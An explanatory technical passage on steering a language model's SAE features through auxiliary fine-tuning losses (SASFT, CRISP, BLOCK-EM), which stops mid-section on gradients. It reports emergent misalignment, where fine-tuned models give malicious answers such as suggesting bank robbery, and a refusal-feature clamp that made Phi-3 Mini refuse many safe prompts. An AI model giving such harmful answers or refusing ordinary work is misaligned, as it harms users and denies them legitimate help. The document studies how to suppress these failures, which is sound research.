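# Steering a language model's internal features through auxiliary loss terms in fine-tuning

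## What does it mean to steer features through the training loss?

Steering features through the training loss means fine-tuning a language model with a loss that depends on the model's internal activity as well as its output. A second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits that activity into thousands of components, or features. Many of them match something a person can name, such as the Chinese language, a refusal to answer, or the voice of a villain. A developer picks some of these features and adds a term to the loss that grows as they move away from the level the developer wants. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, and these changes remain after training ends.

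The main methods for steering features through the training loss date from late 2024 or later. What researchers know about them comes from a handful of studies, mostly on open models with one to nine billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets).

### Activation vectors and fine-tuning

Nearly all current language models are networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is the activation vector, written x below. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, x has 4,096 entries and passes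 through 36 layers. After the last layer, the model converts x into a probability for each possible next token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of such a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each token of the given answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a typical setup, with prompts paired with safe answers, a next-token loss that masks out part of the text, and three passes over the data.

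Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the answers. Two sets of weights can therefore reach the same loss with quite different activations, and then behave differently on prompts that the training data never covered. Cross-entropy also provides no explicit signal against a fault that the example answers don't show. The Qwen Team at Alibaba makes this point in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on a public collection of SAEs for its models, about a model that occasionally switches to the wrong language. Correct answers show the model what to write, but a rare switch may never come up in training.

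Updating all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing resources, so several of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 32, the size in the recipe above, has about 262,000, or 1.6 per cent of that. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as before.

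### The sparse autoencoder

The single entries of x are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. SAEs rest on the premise that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors, and that any one token involves only a few of them. The SAE has an encoder, which gives every feature a score, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from the features that are on:

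f(x) = W_enc x + b

a(x) = ReLU(f(x))

x̂ = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

The score f(x) is the pre-activation. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero to give the activation, a(x). Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The SAE is trained on many stored activation vectors with a loss of the form ‖x − x̂‖² + γ‖a(x)‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by γ, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes having many features active at once.

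*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) lists other common ways to get sparsity. TopK keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. *Qwen-Scope* trains a separate TopK SAE for each layer. For Qwen3-8B, each SAE has about 64,000 features, sixteen times as many as x has entries, and 50 or 100 of those features may be on at any token. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) reports similar sparsity in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where fewer than 50 of 16,000 features had non-negligible activations.

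A toy case makes the formulas concrete. Let x have two entries, x = (2, 1), and let the SAE have three features, with encoder rows (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1) and biases −0.2, −0.1 and −1. The pre-activations are then

- feature 1: 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.0
- feature 2: −1.2 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.5
- feature 3: 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.0

and the activations are 2.0, 0 and 0. If each feature's decoder direction equals its encoder row and b_dec is zero, the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). That misses the true x by (0.4, −0.2). Real SAEs leave a remainder too, and a loss computed from features is blind to whatever sits in it.

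Features 2 and 3 both have an activation of zero, but feature 2 lies half a unit below its threshold and feature 3 lies two units below its own. Only the pre-activation shows this difference. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses pre-activations because a negative score still carries information that is lost in the activation.

### Steering while the model runs

The older use of features is inference-time steering, which *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for such methods, defines as intervening on internal activations during the forward pass without updating the parameters. In its simplest form the developer replaces x with

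x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction of a feature and α the strength, positive to amplify the feature and negative to suppress it. The direction need not come from an SAE. Many methods take the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts instead. SAE features have the attraction that they come ready-made and often have a readable meaning. In one case in *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt and drifted into Chinese halfway through. The team ranked the features by activation, found one for the Chinese language near the top, suppressed it during generation, and got an answer in English.

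In the toy case, steering feature 1 with α = −1 moves x to (1.2, 0.4). This lowers feature 1's pre-activation from 2.0 to 1.0, as intended, and leaves feature 2's unchanged. But it also raises feature 3's pre-activation from −2.0 to −1.4. Such spillover is hard to avoid because 64,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a 4,096-dimensional space.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) shows how much damage a strong intervention can do. The team found a feature tied to refusing dangerous requests in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and clamped it, which means fixing its activation at a constant high value. At a value of 12, refusals of unsafe prompts on the Wild Guard test rose from 58 to 96 per cent, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6 to 68 per cent. Accuracy fell from 69 to 36 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam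 of knowledge, and from 83 to 36 per cent on grade-school mathematics. The model was not refusing the exam questions, so excess caution does not explain the lower scores. A value of 10 preserved more of the model's ability (59 per cent on MMLU), but the model still refused two in five safe prompts. This was a very crude form of steering, with one feature in one layer of one small model held high on every token regardless of the text. Still, the results suggest that a feature with a tidy label may also affect behaviour that the label doesn't describe.

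### Moving the steering into the loss

The training version leaves x alone while the model runs and changes the weights that produce it. Its general form is

L_total = L_task + λ L_feature

L_task is the loss the developer would have used anyway, such as cross-entropy or a loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. L_feature, the feature loss, is computed from the activations or pre-activations of the target features, which are the features chosen for steering. The penalty strength λ sets the weight of L_feature, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, the SAE's encoder computes feature values from the activation vectors at one or more layers, and the feature loss turns those values into a penalty. The SAE stays fixed during training, and the finished model runs without it. Some methods also need a reference model, a frozen copy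 from before fine-tuning, to measure how active each feature was originally.

In the toy case, steering moved x straight along the feature's direction to (1.2, 0.4). Suppose we instead train with a feature loss that penalises any pre-activation of feature 1 above 1.0. Training need not follow that direction, because the penalty is zero at (1.2, 0.4), at (1.5, 0), and at every other point on the line through them. Where the model ends up depends on the task loss and the course of training. This freedom is useful because the model can reduce the feature in whatever way raises the task loss least. It is also the method's weakness, because the pre-activation can fall without a change in the behaviour the developer cares about.

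One reason to steer features through training, even though steering can be done without it, is permanence. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove dangerous knowledge from models whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads such a model can leave out a run-time intervention, and the model will still have the knowledge. A change to the weights is included in the download, though a determined user can fine-tune the model again.

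Deng and colleagues could reduce unintended switches into Chinese by subtracting the Chinese feature at the final layer, but only with a large subtraction. They think this is because the feature is also present in earlier layers. Large changes, or changes at many layers, risk harming the model's other abilities, and the subtraction adds computation to every generated answer.

A training loss can treat one kind of text differently from another, whereas a fixed subtraction at run time applies to every text alike. Deng and colleagues suppress the Chinese features on text in other languages but not on Chinese text. Ashuach and colleagues suppress their target features on expert virology while keeping the model's internal vectors close to the original on general biology, so that a question about how the immune system fights a virus should still get a good answer. Run-time steering can be conditional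 too, if the developer writes a rule for when to switch it on. In training, the model has to learn the rule from the examples and generalise it to new text by itself, which it may do well or badly.

Steering still has one clear advantage, which is that a developer can adjust its strength after deployment, while changing λ requires another training run.

### Emergent misalignment, the main test case

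Several later experiments target emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming.

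Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many more settings, including training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. When a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers count an answer as misaligned only if it shows intent to harm or control people or promotes something illegal or unethical, a stricter standard than that of the original study.

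They then applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. Ten of them strongly controlled the behaviour. Adding the strongest, which the researchers labelled "toxic persona", to the original model produces misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppresses them. This is evidence that the features cause the behaviour, though it does not prove that only these features can produce it.

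*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the directions linked to misalignment before any misaligned model exists, and argues that the bad fine-tuning draws on something already present. Earlier work had mostly identified these directions in models that were already misaligned, which leaves open whether they are a cause or a by-product. If the paper is right, this would help when using a feature loss, because an SAE trained on the original model can then contain the features that need watching.

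The case also suits such experiments because the developer wants the model to learn a narrow task but not a broad side effect, so success and failure are easy to measure. The set-up is artificial, though, since the task the model should learn is itself giving bad advice.

### Earlier penalties and the four main methods

Penalties on internal activations do not require SAEs. The clearest examples without them come from unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. RMU (Li et al., 2024) trains a model so that its activations on dangerous text line up with a fixed random direction. ELM (Gandikota et al., 2024) trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as it would a harmless alternative. Both add terms that keep activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

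These methods act on the whole activation vector. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this damages related harmless knowledge and may make the model incoherent on the topic or cause it to change the subject abruptly. They are promoting a rival method, so their argument calls for some caution, but the reasoning is sound enough. A penalty on selected features might separate what is specific to the dangerous text from what it shares with ordinary text, which a penalty on the whole vector cannot do.

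Four methods built on SAE features recur in the chapters ahead:

- FPO (Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization), from Yin and colleagues, trains on preferred and rejected answers and limits how far the most active features move from their values in the reference model.
- CRISP (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections), from Ashuach and colleagues, lowers features that are active on dangerous text and holds the model steady on related harmless text.
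- SASFT (Sparse Autoencoder-guided Supervised Finetuning), from Deng and colleagues, adds to ordinary SFT a penalty on the features of a language that the model should not be using at that moment.
- BLOCK-EM, from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalises a small set of features tied to emergent misalignment, and only when fine-tuning pushes them past the reference model's level in the harmful direction.

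Unlike the other three methods, FPO targets whichever features are most active, regardless of what they mean. Its purpose is to keep preference training stable with little computation. The other three aim to remove an unwanted behaviour, so they depend on finding the right features for it.

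## Which features should the loss act on?

An SAE for one layer of a mid-sized model has between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and a developer has to pick a few of them as target features. FPO takes the most active ones. SASFT and CRISP choose features by comparing how active each one is on different kinds of text. BLOCK-EM makes this comparison too, and also tests how each feature affects the model's answers.

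### Comparing languages

For SASFT, Deng and colleagues need features specific to one language, say Chinese. They run the model on text in several languages and collect the activation vectors at a given layer. For each feature s and language L they then compute

ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − γ(s, L)

Here μ is the feature's mean activation on text in L, and γ is the average of its mean activations in each of the other languages, so every other language counts equally. The features with the highest ν become the target features for L.

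Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 6.0 on Chinese, 0.3 on Russian and 0.1 on Thai. Its mean over the other two languages is 0.2, so its score for Chinese is 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8. A punctuation feature that averages 7.0 on Chinese and 6.8 on both of the others scores only 0.2, even though it is more active on Chinese than the first feature. Because the score is a difference rather than a ratio, it favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 0.5 on Chinese and exactly zero elsewhere would be more specific to Chinese than the first feature but rank far below it.

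A high score shows that a feature is active on Chinese text, but not that it makes the model write Chinese. Deng and colleagues therefore looked at answers that had switched into Chinese by mistake, and found that the Chinese feature's pre-activation rose over the tokens just before the switch. Subtracting that feature at run time reduced the switches, while subtracting an English feature had hardly any effect. This suggests that the reduction came from subtracting the Chinese feature in particular, not from the disturbance that subtracting any feature would cause.

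Language is probably the easiest case for this kind of selection, because text is plentiful and Chinese text is easy to identify. Even so, penalising several of the top-ranked Chinese features reduced switching more, and more consistently, than penalising any single one.

### Comparing a target corpus with a retain corpus

For CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues use a target corpus that covers what the model should forget and a retain corpus that covers related material it should keep. For biosecurity, they sampled 5,000 research abstracts on expert virology and 5,000 on general biology, and cut each to 1,000 characters. They run the model over both corpora and record every feature's activation at every token.

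The selection has two steps. The first takes the k features with the largest difference in activation count,

Δφ(i) = φ(i, target) − φ(i, retain)

where φ(i, D) is the number of tokens in corpus D at which feature i has an activation above zero. The second step computes a ratio for each of these k features,

ρ(i) = A(i, target) / (A(i, retain) + ε)

where A(i, D) is the sum of the feature's activations over the whole corpus and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Features with a ratio below a threshold τ drop out. Ashuach and colleagues repeat this for each layer they train on.

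Three invented features show why both steps are there. For simplicity, each has an activation of 1 whenever it is on.

| Invented feature | Target tokens | Retain tokens | Δφ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic prose | 90,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 | 1.3 |
| Viral replication | 12,000 | 600 | 11,400 | 20 |
| Name of one rare toxin | 40 | 0 | 40 | enormous |

Ranking by count difference alone would put academic prose first, while ranking by ratio alone would put the toxin first, based on only 40 tokens. If k is 2 and τ is 3, the first step removes the toxin and the second removes academic prose, leaving viral replication. Since φ is a raw count, the two corpora should be about the same size, or common features will look specific to the larger one.

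The procedure selects features that separate the two corpora, so an incidental difference between them could get a feature selected even if it has nothing to do with dangerous knowledge. For cybersecurity, the target passages came from searching GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing", and the retain passages from searching for phrases such as "data structures". When Ashuach and colleagues inspected the top biosecurity features in one layer of each model, most concerned pathogens, transmission and biological threats, while the features common to both corpora mostly marked formatting and sentence structure.

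### Features that accompany a behaviour and features that cause it

A model that has become broadly misaligned after training on bad financial advice may have more active features for money and investment, for a confident tone, and for the voice of a villain. Perhaps only the villain feature causes the misalignment. If so, penalising the money features would interfere with the financial task without reducing the misalignment. Comparing activations cannot show which feature is the cause, because they all rose together. Finding the cause requires changing one feature while leaving the rest of the model as it was, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

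Ustaomeroglu and Qu build such a test into BLOCK-EM. They compare a base model with a copy they deliberately made misaligned. In the main experiment, the base model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the copy was trained for one pass on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The SAE has about 131,000 features and takes its input from layer 20 of 32.

In the first stage they run both models on 44 prompts, taken from Wang and colleagues, that are meant to bring out deception and other harmful behaviour. For each feature k they compute

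Δ_k = (mean activation in the misaligned model) − (mean activation in the base model)

and keep the 250 features with the largest rises and the 250 with the largest falls.

The second stage steers these 500 candidates one at a time by adding α s d to x at every token. Here d is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and s is the median length of an activation vector at that layer, about 14.9. A strength of α = 0.7 therefore adds a vector 70 per cent as long as a typical x, which is a hard push. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steer the base model at this strength in the direction that the bad fine-tuning moved the feature, to see if this induces misalignment. They steer the misaligned model at 0.4 in the opposite direction, to see if this repairs it. Another language model grades each answer for severity from 1 to 5, and a 4 or a 5 counts as misaligned. If m is the share of prompts with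 a misaligned answer, the score is

score(k) = [m_base(steered) − m_base(unsteered)] + [m_mis(unsteered) − m_mis(steered)]

The 40 best features among those that rose and the 40 best among those that fell go through to the third stage.

Using one fixed strength for every feature could make the comparison unfair, because some features may need stronger steering than others, and some may make the model's answers incoherent at lower strengths. The third stage therefore tests strengths from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and scores each feature at the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Suppose that steering one feature at 0.7 makes 30 per cent of the base model's answers misaligned and 25 per cent incoherent, while at 0.5, the greatest strength within the cap, the figures are 18 and 8 per cent. The feature's induction score is then 18 points rather than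 30. Without the cap, a feature could also appear to repair misalignment simply by making the answers incoherent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu keep the 20 best features. They give each one a positive sign if the bad fine-tuning raised it and a negative sign if the fine-tuning lowered it, so that the feature loss can act only on movement in the harmful direction. For their main experiments, they required every feature to show some induction and some repair, then ranked the features by repair alone rather than by the summed score. They found no meaningful difference in results between the two methods.

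Features are selected in stages to save computation. With one answer per prompt, the second stage already takes 44,000 answers (500 features, two models, 44 prompts), and a full sweep over all 500 candidates would take about fifteen times as many. This saving makes the ranking less precise. Each prompt counts for 2.3 percentage points, so the order of closely ranked features must be partly noise. The chosen features average 24 points on the combined score, so a typical one controls only part of the behaviour.

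### What happens with other sets of features

Steering shows that a large change to a feature's activation can change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning normally works through that feature. Training with different target features and comparing the results gives more direct evidence.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data leaves the model giving misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of a separate set of test prompts. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the feature loss to 20 features picked at random, misalignment did not fall. This is a weak test, since most of the 131,000 features are off at any given token and penalizing them would rarely have an effect. In a more informative comparison, they applied the loss to the 20 features with the largest activation shifts, skipping both steering stages. This partly reduced misalignment, but much less than the full procedure. Large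 shifts are evidently only a weak guide to which features cause the misalignment.

The signs also matter. Randomly shuffling them while keeping the same 20 features weakened the suppression substantially, as did penalising only the features that rose or only those that fell.

In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of target features from 1 to 20. Misalignment fell as the set grew, with a pronounced drop at about 13 features. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13 had a weak effect, so the drop seems to come from penalising enough features together.

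They also built 15 other sets of 20 to 100 features, which were larger or came from different sources. Some came from a model trained on bad health advice, and some from a model in which misalignment had returned despite the feature loss. At a given size, no source or ranking rule had a large or consistent advantage. Size mattered more, and larger sets generally suppressed more misalignment. But sufficiently large sets also made the model worse at the narrow task it was supposed to learn, and a high penalty strength on a large set could destabilise training. The best set overall had 42 features, though the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. At the same penalty strength, it is reported to reduce misalignment by either 95 or 97 per cent and improve performance on the narrow task by either 25 or 40 per cent. At a similar strength, the main 20-feature set reduced misalignment by 93 per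 cent and worsened performance on the task by 4 per cent.

Ranking features individually may not produce the best set, even when each score is accurate. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines this for inference-time steering on three tasks. With every ranking method, adding more top-ranked features eventually helped little or made results worse. When the researchers replaced the lower-ranked half of a set with random picks from somewhat further down the ranking, some of the new sets beat the original. A feature loss may be less sensitive to poor choices, since penalising a feature that training was not going to move does no harm, whereas steering with it always changes x. BLOCK-EM's steady gains up to 20 features fit this explanation but do not test it.

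### Features that respond to the input without affecting the output

The steering results for random picks suggest a more general problem: what activates a feature need not match the feature's effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which push the model towards particular tokens. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into token scores, and take the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20.

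For the output score they steer the feature hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered), with P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p and r are the probability and rank of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, and |V| is the size of the model's vocabulary. For any likely token the bracket is close to 1, so the score is mostly the rise in that token's probability.

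One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength has no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. Across 6,800 randomly sampled features in two Gemma models, few scored high on both measures. Features with high input scores dominated the first half of the layers, and features with high output scores dominated the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between.

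Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average number of concept words per steered text by roughly 0.4, from about 0.5 or 0.6. Some of this increase is to be expected, because the score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens. AxBench, an outside benchmark for steering methods, is a fairer test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over its published result for SAEs, but their own SAE steering beat that result even without the filter. Adding the filter raised their score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). The rest of the improvement must come from other differences in the set-up.

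All three researchers also worked on CRISP, which nevertheless selects features by activation alone. That may be reasonable for unlearning. Even if a virology feature only responds to the topic, later layers could use it to retrieve the facts, and lowering its activation would then help.

A feature with a low output score can still matter to a broad behaviour. BLOCK-EM works at layer 20 of 32, at about the depth where both scores were low in the Gemma models. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure at the last layer, where output features should be plentiful, the suppression was much weaker. The comparison is imperfect because their only SAE for that layer came from the version of Llama without instruction training. Still, harmful advice has no fixed vocabulary, so a score based on 20 favoured tokens could easily miss a feature that encourages it.

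### How reliable is the dictionary?

Every procedure so far takes the SAE's features as given. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how far they depend on chance. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired up the features of two SAEs so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular.)

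Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42 per cent of their features on Pythia-160M, a small research model, and two with 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. The shared proportion was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU ones. Some unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a label that predicted its activations well, but the other SAE had no similar feature.

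Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of decomposing the activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. The best feature for a loss to target may therefore be missing from a developer's SAE. This could matter little if several other features together cover the same direction, which is another reason to penalise more than one. BLOCK-EM's 15 alternative sets do not show how much the choice of SAE matters, because they vary the misaligned model and the ranking rule but all come from the same SAE.

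A single feature may also cover only part of a concept. In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes several more specific features in a larger SAE, and a penalty on one of them does not act directly on the others. Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Since "lion" always starts with L, the SAE can add the L direction to the lion feature and leave the general feature off, which makes the activations sparser. The general feature then activates on most L words but not on "lion". In the same way, a feature for viruses might stay off wherever a feature for influenza is on, and a loss computed from the virus feature's activation would miss those cases.

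Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, try to reduce absorption by replacing 30 per cent of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "...", so that words that usually occur together do so less often. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, the score with 20 active features per token rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. With 80 active features, the Gemma score fell from 99.0 to 97.3. The benefit is modest and seems to occur mainly in very sparse SAEs.

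Choosing features by their labels can also lead to errors. Among the biosecurity features that CRISP selected in Gemma-2-2B, the public database Neuronpedia described one as related to flowers and another as related to financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the flower feature was also active on text about viral replication, and the financial one on text about poisoning and terrorism. A developer choosing by label would have missed both. But if the flower feature also responds to flowers, suppressing it may affect how the model writes about them.

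*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights during its training. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of usable features that recurred across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, it also cut the number of usable features from 16,384 to 1,699 in the SAEs used for steering, so the number of reproducible features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

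Steering with randomly chosen features succeeded in 6.3 per cent of trials with the ordinary SAE and 13.0 per cent with the penalised one. The second figure excludes the 115 of 300 features for which automatic labelling failed. If steering had also failed for all of those, the rate would be 8 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, which training a smaller SAE would achieve more simply. With the ordinary SAE, the quality of a feature's label barely predicted whether steering with it would work (a rank correlation of 0.06). With the penalised SAE, the correlation was 0.14, which is still weak. The model has only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of those in most feature-loss experiments, so these results may not carry over to larger models.

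### What the developer needs in advance

All three procedures require a trained SAE for the right model and layer. Deng and colleagues had to train their own for the Qwen3 models. The procedures' other requirements differ considerably.

| Method | Text | Other requirements | Steering test for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASFT | Text sorted by language | None | No |
| CRISP | A target corpus and a related retain corpus of similar size | None | No |
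| BLOCK-EM | Prompts that bring out the failure | A misaligned copy of the model and a model to grade answers | Yes, in both directions |

BLOCK-EM offers the best evidence that its features matter, but it needs an example of the failure. Emergent misalignment is easy to reproduce, since a few thousand bad answers and one short training run are enough to produce a misaligned copy of the model. The developer does not need a copy for every kind of bad data, because features found with financial advice also work in other domains, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their feature sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that others can skip the search. But someone still had to see the failure first, reproduce it and write prompts that reveal it. The paper on a pre-existing persona subspace extracts directions linked to misalignment before any misaligned model exists, which may remove the need for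 a misaligned copy. Those directions would still need a steering test on the base model, and without a misaligned copy the developer could not test whether steering repairs the misalignment.

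## How is the loss term built, and what does its gradient do?

A feature loss turns the values of the target features into one number that training can lower. SASFT, CRISP and BLOCK-EM all penalise the amount by which a feature's pre-activation exceeds a threshold, though their formulas look quite different. They differ in where the threshold lies, how fast the penalty grows above it, and which text the penalty covers.

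### The three formulas

Suppose a developer wants to stop unintended switches into language L. For SASFT, Deng and colleagues penalise the target features for L on training text in every other language j:

L_SASFT = mean over tokens in languages j ≠ L of Σ_s ReLU(f_s(x) − α_s,j)

Here f_s(x) is the pre-activation of feature s, and α_s,j is its average on text in language j, which the researchers estimate before training. A function like this, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, is called a hinge. The total loss is cross-entropy plus λ times this term.

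CRISP has no cross-entropy term. Ashuach and colleagues combine three other terms, the first of which lowers the target features on the target corpus:

L_unlearn = mean over target tokens t and target features i of [a_i(t) + κ c_t]

The activation of feature i at token t is a_i(t), c_t is the mean activation of all the SAE's features at that token, and κ is a multiplier. The c_t part lowers overall feature activity on dangerous text, including that of harmless features. It is small unless κ is large. If 50 of 16,000 features are on and their average activation is 2.0, c_t is about 0.006.

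Nothing in L_unlearn keeps the model usable, so the other two terms have to. The retention term is the mean of ‖x − x_ref‖² over the retain corpus, where x_ref is the activation vector of the reference model at the same token. The coherence term has the same form, but it applies to the final layer and to only 20 short passages per domain, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. One of them explains how vaccines work. The full loss is

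L_total = u L_unlearn + r L_retain + q L_coherence

with three weights for the developer to set.

BLOCK-EM goes back to cross-entropy plus a feature loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu split the target features into K⁺, which the bad fine-tuning raised, and K⁻, which it lowered:

L_BLOCK-EM = mean over answer tokens of [Σ_K⁺ ReLU(a_k − a_k,ref)² + Σ_K⁻ ReLU(a_k,ref − a_k)²]

A feature in K⁺ adds to the loss only when its activation is above the reference model's at the same token, and a feature in K⁻ adds to the loss only when its activation is below the reference model's. The loss term excludes prompt tokens.

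All three loss terms are built on the same hinge when written in pre-activations. With a ReLU encoder, CRISP's a_i is ReLU(f_i − 0), a hinge with its threshold at zero. For the K⁺ features, ReLU(a_k − a_k,ref) equals ReLU(f_k − a_k,ref) because the reference activation is never negative.

| Penalty | Text it covers | Threshold for the pre-activation | Growth above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
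| SASFT | All languages except L | The feature's average in that language | Linear |
| CRISP, activation part | Target corpus | Zero | Linear |
| BLOCK-EM, K⁺ features | Answers in the training data | The reference activation at the same token | Squared |

### One feature and three tokens

For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and one target feature's pre-activations on them are −0.4, 0.2 and 1.0 in the reference model. After some training, they are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. In this example, the feature belongs to K⁺ and its SASFT threshold is −0.1.

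| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pre-activation | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | |
| Trained pre-activation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
| SASFT | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| CRISP, activation part | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| BLOCK-EM | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.193 |

The pre-activation rose by 0.7 at both of the first two tokens, but BLOCK-EM penalises the second far more than the first. At token 1 the pre-activation rose from −0.4 to 0.3, but the reference activation is zero, so only the 0.3 above zero counts. If the pre-activation had risen from −0.4 to −0.05, BLOCK-EM and CRISP would both have given a penalty of zero, while SASFT would have given 0.05.

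On the third token, the feature has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, which is the harmless direction. Only BLOCK-EM applies no gradient there, while SASFT and CRISP still push the feature further down.

The losses differ because the methods have different purposes. BLOCK-EM is designed for a sound reference model that fine-tuning might damage. Its loss is zero before training starts, and it cannot correct a fault that the reference model already has. SASFT and CRISP are designed to remove something already present in the reference model. With the reference values in the example, the SASFT loss is 0.47 and the CRISP loss is 0.40, so both affect training from the first step. A penalty on movement beyond the reference level would be useless for unlearning, because the reference model already contains the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

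### From the penalty to the weights

The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change raises it fastest, and training moves the other way. For one feature, the pre-activation at token t is f_t = w · x_t + b, where w is the feature's row of the encoder matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the activation vector is

∂L/∂x_t = g_t w

where g_t is the slope of the loss with respect to f_t. With N tokens, the slopes above the threshold are

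- SASFT and CRISP's activation part: g_t = 1/N
- BLOCK-EM, K⁺ features: g_t = 2(a_t − a_t,ref)/N

and below the threshold they are zero. In the example, SASFT and CRISP have a slope of 0.33 at every token, while BLOCK-EM has slopes of 0.20, 0.47 and 0.

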